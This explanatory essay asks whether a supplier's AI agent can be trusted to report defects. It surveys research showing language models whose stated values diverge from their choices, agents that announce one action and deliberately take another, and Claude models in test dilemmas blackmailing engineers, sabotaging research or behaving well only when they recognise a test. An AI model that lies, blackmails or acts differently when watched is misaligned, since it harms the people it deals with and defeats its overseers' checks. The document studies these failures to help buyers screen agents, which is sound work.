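The furniture maker wants a varnish supplier that is candid about defects. A supplier could back a narrow promise with a deposit: "We test every batch for drying time before we ship it. If a batch fails, we tell its buyers within two days." It could not do the same for "we value candour", because nobody could say exactly when it had broken that promise.

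To make this a warrant, the supplier would give the deposit to a third party and send a sealed sample of every batch to an independent laboratory. The laboratory would retest some samples, chosen at random, and check whether the supplier had warned its customers about any that failed. The promise to test every batch is essential, because a supplier that promised only to report failures could avoid finding any by not testing.

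Suppose hiding a bad batch saves the supplier $2,000 and the laboratory retests one batch in five. The deposit must be more than $10,000 to make hiding unprofitable. If the laboratory wrongly condemns 1% of the good batches it retests, a deposit of that size costs an honest supplier an average of $20 per batch, plus whatever the supplier could have earned with the money while it was on deposit.

The warrant covers only drying time, but a candid supplier would also report problems that nobody thought to test for. It might notice, for example, that a new solvent gives some workers headaches or that the varnish turns yellow after a year in sunlight. A supplier that doesn't care about candour can report every failed drying test, keep its deposit and say nothing about these other problems. Both kinds of supplier would offer the warrant, so the furniture maker could not use it to tell which one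 is candid.

The warrant can still make a mimic less harmful. In the earlier break-even example, 40% of candidates were real matches worth 10 each, and accepting everyone lost 5 per candidate if they all made the right statement. Suppose every candidate now offers the warrant, and mimics behave well on everything it covers, so the loss from each mimic falls from 15 to 5. Accepting everyone then earns 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 per candidate. A buyer that could tell which suppliers were really candid would earn 4 per candidate. The furniture maker loses the difference of 3 because the warrant leaves part of the value uninsured.

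That loss can grow if a supplier moves its staff from watching for unexpected problems to passing the drying test. Once the average loss from a mimic rises above about 6.7, a buyer that accepts everyone loses money again. A buyer that ignores any claim not backed by a deposit makes this worse, because it gives a supplier no credit for being candid about anything else. The furniture maker could ask for a new warrant each time an unexpected problem is discovered, but the first buyer to meet each problem would still depend on the supplier to be candid without one.

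## Whether an AI agent's account of its values predicts its conduct

Suppose the varnish supplier also uses an AI agent, and the furniture maker's agent asks it whether it would report a defect that nobody else had noticed. The supplier's agent says yes. It may be lying and planning to hide such defects. The supplier may be misrepresenting the agent by having it recite a script, then giving it other instructions once the order arrives. Or the agent may be sincere but wrong about itself. For a language model, "sincere" can only mean that neither its instructions nor its reasoning contain a plan to mislead. Deposits and penalties can deter the supplier from lying and give it a reason to test its agent, but they can't deter the agent from being wrong about itself.

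### What models say they value and what they choose

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. It treats the principles a model gives in answer to a general question as its stated preferences and its decisions in detailed situations as its revealed preferences.

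Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared the stated values of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the values revealed by their choices. They took 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. The models first stated which of two values they preferred, and then chose between actions in dilemmas where the values conflicted. For both models, privacy ranked 14th in the stated preferences and first in the choices of action. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and −1 a reversed one, the correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings did not reliably predict the revealed ones, even in reverse. The models' choices were also more consistent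 across contexts than their statements were across different wordings of the question.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tested six models on 14,784 actions, each expressing one of Schwartz's values, and found substantial gaps between the models' stated values and their actions. The size of the gap varied by value, culture and social topic.

Part of the mismatch comes from how researchers ask about values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models, but let them answer "equal" or "depends" when asked about values in the abstract, and ranked the values using only the firm answers. For one large Llama model, the correlation between this ranking and its choices rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Under this method, more capable models' choices also tended to match their stated values better. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas,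 the correlation fell to around zero or below, because many of them rarely chose.

A screener could copy the first change by allowing "it depends" as an answer and counting only firm answers. This would often leave few answers to count, since every model gave non-committal answers to at least 48% of the abstract questions, and some gave only non-committal answers. The method also reduces noise without detecting lies, because a mimic can firmly claim whichever value the buyer is looking for.

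When Mahajan and colleagues put agents' stated values into their instructions to bring their conduct closer to those values, a few small models became more consistent, many became less so, and the Claude models consistently got worse. They cite an earlier study in which such instructions improved the match by about 23% for a set of three values but only 4% for a set of six. Short instructions may work better, which would also fit Erlei and Meub's markets, where naming a single goal greatly changed the sellers' conduct.

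Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found in *The Personality Illusion* that assigning a model a personality changed its description of itself in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. An operator can therefore end up with a misleading profile unintentionally. Asking the agent to think first may not help either. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that their dialogue departed from their stated values even when they reasoned explicitly. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning, so a supplier that wants candid messages should check the messages themselves.

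In most of these studies, the "revealed" choice is itself an answer about an imagined situation. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used a stricter test, requiring 20 models from ten providers to carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences, such as a dislike of obscene questions. However, the study tested preferences about tasks, not commitments to customers, and nobody seems to have tested candour as strictly.

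### When an agent is wrong about its own reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied choices in which the model had no reason to deceive anyone. They asked small models from four families to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. Two drugs, for example, might differ in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. From each model's choices on 400 such problems, they estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute, then used those weights to work out which attribute had contributed most to each of its choices on 100 new problems.

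Suppose an agent's past choices of solvent imply a weight of 1.0 per level of safety and 0.7 per level of price. It now picks a solvent that is one level safer and two levels cheaper than the alternative, though less durable. Safety contributed 1.0 to the choice and price 1.4. If the agent says it chose the solvent for its safety, it is wrong about its main reason, but nobody could tell from this purchase alone.

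The estimated weights predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute that the model named matched the calculated one only 61% of the time. The 61% figure probably understates how accurately the models reported their reasons, because when the weights predict the wrong option, a sensible reason for the actual choice cannot match the calculated one. If all the matches came from the correctly predicted 80%, the models named the right attribute in about 76% of those cases. They also almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. GPT-5-mini named the calculated attribute more often than the smaller GPT-5-nano in all three subject areas (drugs, public policy and software), so the newest large models may report their reasons even more accurately.

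A buyer can use the same method to screen a supplier's agent. The screener could give the agent 50 trade-offs between candour, speed and cost, and estimate from its answers how much weight it gives each, rather than asking it what it cares about. This would expose an agent that was mistaken about its own values, but an agent that was lying could answer all 50 to fit the values it claims.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

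Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, looked for planned lies by separating what an agent intended, announced and did. Groups of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, told the others in turn what it would do, and chose its action after seeing all the announcements, which were not binding. Afterwards, the agents learned what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

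In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 5 points more than the cheap one to the diner who orders it. It adds 6 to the bill, but that diner pays only 1.2 of this, so each diner always does better by ordering it. Yet everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one.

Each model's honesty depended heavily on the game. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups that all ran on the same model:

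| Model | Most honest game | Least honest game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (reward depends on the group's lowest effort) | 61.9% (one player must volunteer to pay) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (reward depends on the group's lowest effort) | 96.7% (splitting a bill) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing in a shared lake) | 98.6% (going to a bar that may be crowded) |

Where broken announcements were most common, more than 90% were premeditated, meaning that the private plan already described a different action from the one announced. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. It seems to have changed its plan after seeing the others' announcements.

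Some broken announcements hurt no one. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so each earned almost 3. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they did so by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and each earned 2. A screener that counted only broken announcements would rate the two models about the same.

Agents that believed what they heard did worse in mixed groups. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The Llama agent lost more when it spoke last, apparently because it had heard more false announcements to act on. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, where an agent that breaks its word does not directly benefit from being trusted.

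When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the dining game together, both announced the cheap dish in the first round but mostly ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although they were still ordering the expensive dish and earning 2. The ratings measured whether a partner ordered what it announced, not whether it cared about others, so a buyer that wants both qualities has to check them separately.

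The experiment may have encouraged lying, because the instructions told every agent to maximise its own outcome and the planning step asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action, and that their rates are not estimates for agents in ordinary use. Written reasoning may become even less revealing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A buyer would rarely see another firm's private plans anyway.

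### Reading values from conduct

A buyer can hope to see a record of an agent's actions. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested how much such a record reveals when the agent's motives and beliefs are already known. They had one small model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters exploring a grid full of encounters. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems, which combined good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. Programs trained on more than 800,000 recorded steps then tried to identify the motives and belief systems of new characters.

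They recognised the motive 98% to 100% of the time but the belief system at most 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A character that wants wealth collects it at every opportunity, but one that helps a stranger may be kind, expect a favour in return or want an ally. Starace and Soule cite a proof by Ng and Russell that infinitely many sets of goals can produce the same best course of action, so more data of the same kind may not show which goals are behind it. The furniture maker could probably learn from such records that a supplier's agent puts speed first, but not whether it thinks customers are owed the truth.

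The 34% may be partly due to the model playing its characters poorly. In one encounter, a warden offered a "chaotic evil" character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reported him to the authorities. Starace and Soule suggest that the model's safety training often softened its conduct. If so, some of the assigned beliefs never showed up in the record, and no program could have recovered them. The programs also did worse on characters played by other models, so a screener might have to learn each model's habits separately.

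### How far trained character carries over

Developers try to give a model values that hold in situations nobody trained it for. Where they succeed, a buyer can learn something about an agent from its model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. Their tests put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. These are the average rates of misconduct for Claude Sonnet 4:

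| Extra training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of the examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice was much less like the tests, and it used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples. The model trained on the advice also did best on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A buyer who sees a good test score should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on similar tests.

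Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better tended to behave better. This is the best evidence here that a model's account of its values can match its conduct, but these models had learned the text in training. If a supplier only pastes the same text into its agent's instructions, the agent may state the values without acting on them.

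Two other results suggest that a model does not always take on the character it was trained to have. After this training, models answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Firms often choose their own names for their agents, so a buyer should test an agent under the name and instructions it will have when deployed.

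Lindsey, writing seven months later, is less optimistic. He says alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to particular tests but none that carries over everywhere.

Another weakness of tests is that a model may recognise them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on models' inner workings, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in tests it had recognised as such. That result does not show how the model would behave in a situation it believed was real.

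### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have considered agents that do not have to describe themselves because others can read their code. Suppose two firms play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 2 if both deal fairly and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 3 and the other loses 1. Two selfish firms that cannot read each other's code both cheat and earn nothing.

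In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. One such program deals fairly if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and otherwise cheats. If two firms both submit this program, each earns 2. A firm that submits anything else is cheated and earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching. A pair of programs with this property is called a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

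Exact matching is fragile because it compares the programs' text rather than their conduct. If one firm adds a comment or renames a variable, the two programs cheat each other, even though they would do the same thing in every case. If two honest firms wrote their programs separately, the programs would almost certainly not match.

An alternative program looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other side will cooperate. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it cheats. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough. Roughly, it can be proved from their code that if a short enough proof that both cooperate exists, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove that a statement is true if it is provable can also prove the statement itself. A version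 of the theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that both programs cooperate. The two programs need not have the same code, because each relies only on what it can prove about the other.

Nobody can yet produce a comparable proof about how a large language model will treat a customer, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers rather than a few readable rules. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models to interpret the other side's program approximately. This method can handle differences in wording, but it replaces a proof with a judgment that can be wrong.

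In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs for repeated games, both in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the programs were cooperative, but others were deceptive or simply maximised their own payoff, even though everyone could read the code.

### What signatures and attestation can establish

All these games assume that the program a player shows is the one that runs. A supplier could show the buyer a model with admirable instructions and use something else for the work. A digital signature, like the one on an agent card, does not prevent this. If a certificate ties the signature to a registered company, the buyer knows whom to blame, but not what software produced the message.

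Hardware attestation lets a buyer check what software a supplier is running. Some processors can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the software they load and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The buyer sends a fresh random number to be included in the signed report, so that the supplier can't reuse an old report. If the fingerprint covers the model's files and its written instructions, the buyer can check that both are the ones it expected. In the extended version of Chassang's farming economy, this would expose impostors that display one constitution and run another.

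Attestation checks for an exact match, so it is as fragile as Tennenholtz's identical programs. Changing a comma in the instructions changes the fingerprint completely, and the fingerprint does not show whether the change matters. A buyer needs a list of approved versions and must extend it after every update. If the supplier wants to keep its instructions secret, an independent examiner could read them and publish only the fingerprint and a verdict.

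The buyer must also trust the chip's security and its maker. An attestation report made when the software starts does not cover what the agent reads afterwards, such as its memory of earlier deals or a message from the owner telling it not to mention a bad batch. Attestation is also useful only if it covers the system that decides what customers hear about defects, and the supplier could leave that decision to a person or another program while the attested agent negotiates.

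Attestation is most useful when combined with tests. Suppose the furniture maker tries an approved version of the supplier's agent on 300 varied cases of defective varnish, and the agent reports the defect every time. If real defects resemble the test cases and the agent behaves the same way outside tests, the furniture maker can be 95% confident that the agent would hide fewer than 1% of real defects. Attestation then shows that the supplier is running the version that passed, which the supplier's word could not establish.

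An attestation report can identify which version of an agent is running, but it cannot show how that version will act in a different kind of case. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a report would have correctly identified Claude Opus 4.6 both in the game where it never broke an announcement and in the game where it broke 62% of its announcements. If none of the 300 test cases involves a solvent that gives the supplier's own workers headaches, passing them is little evidence of whether the agent would mention it.
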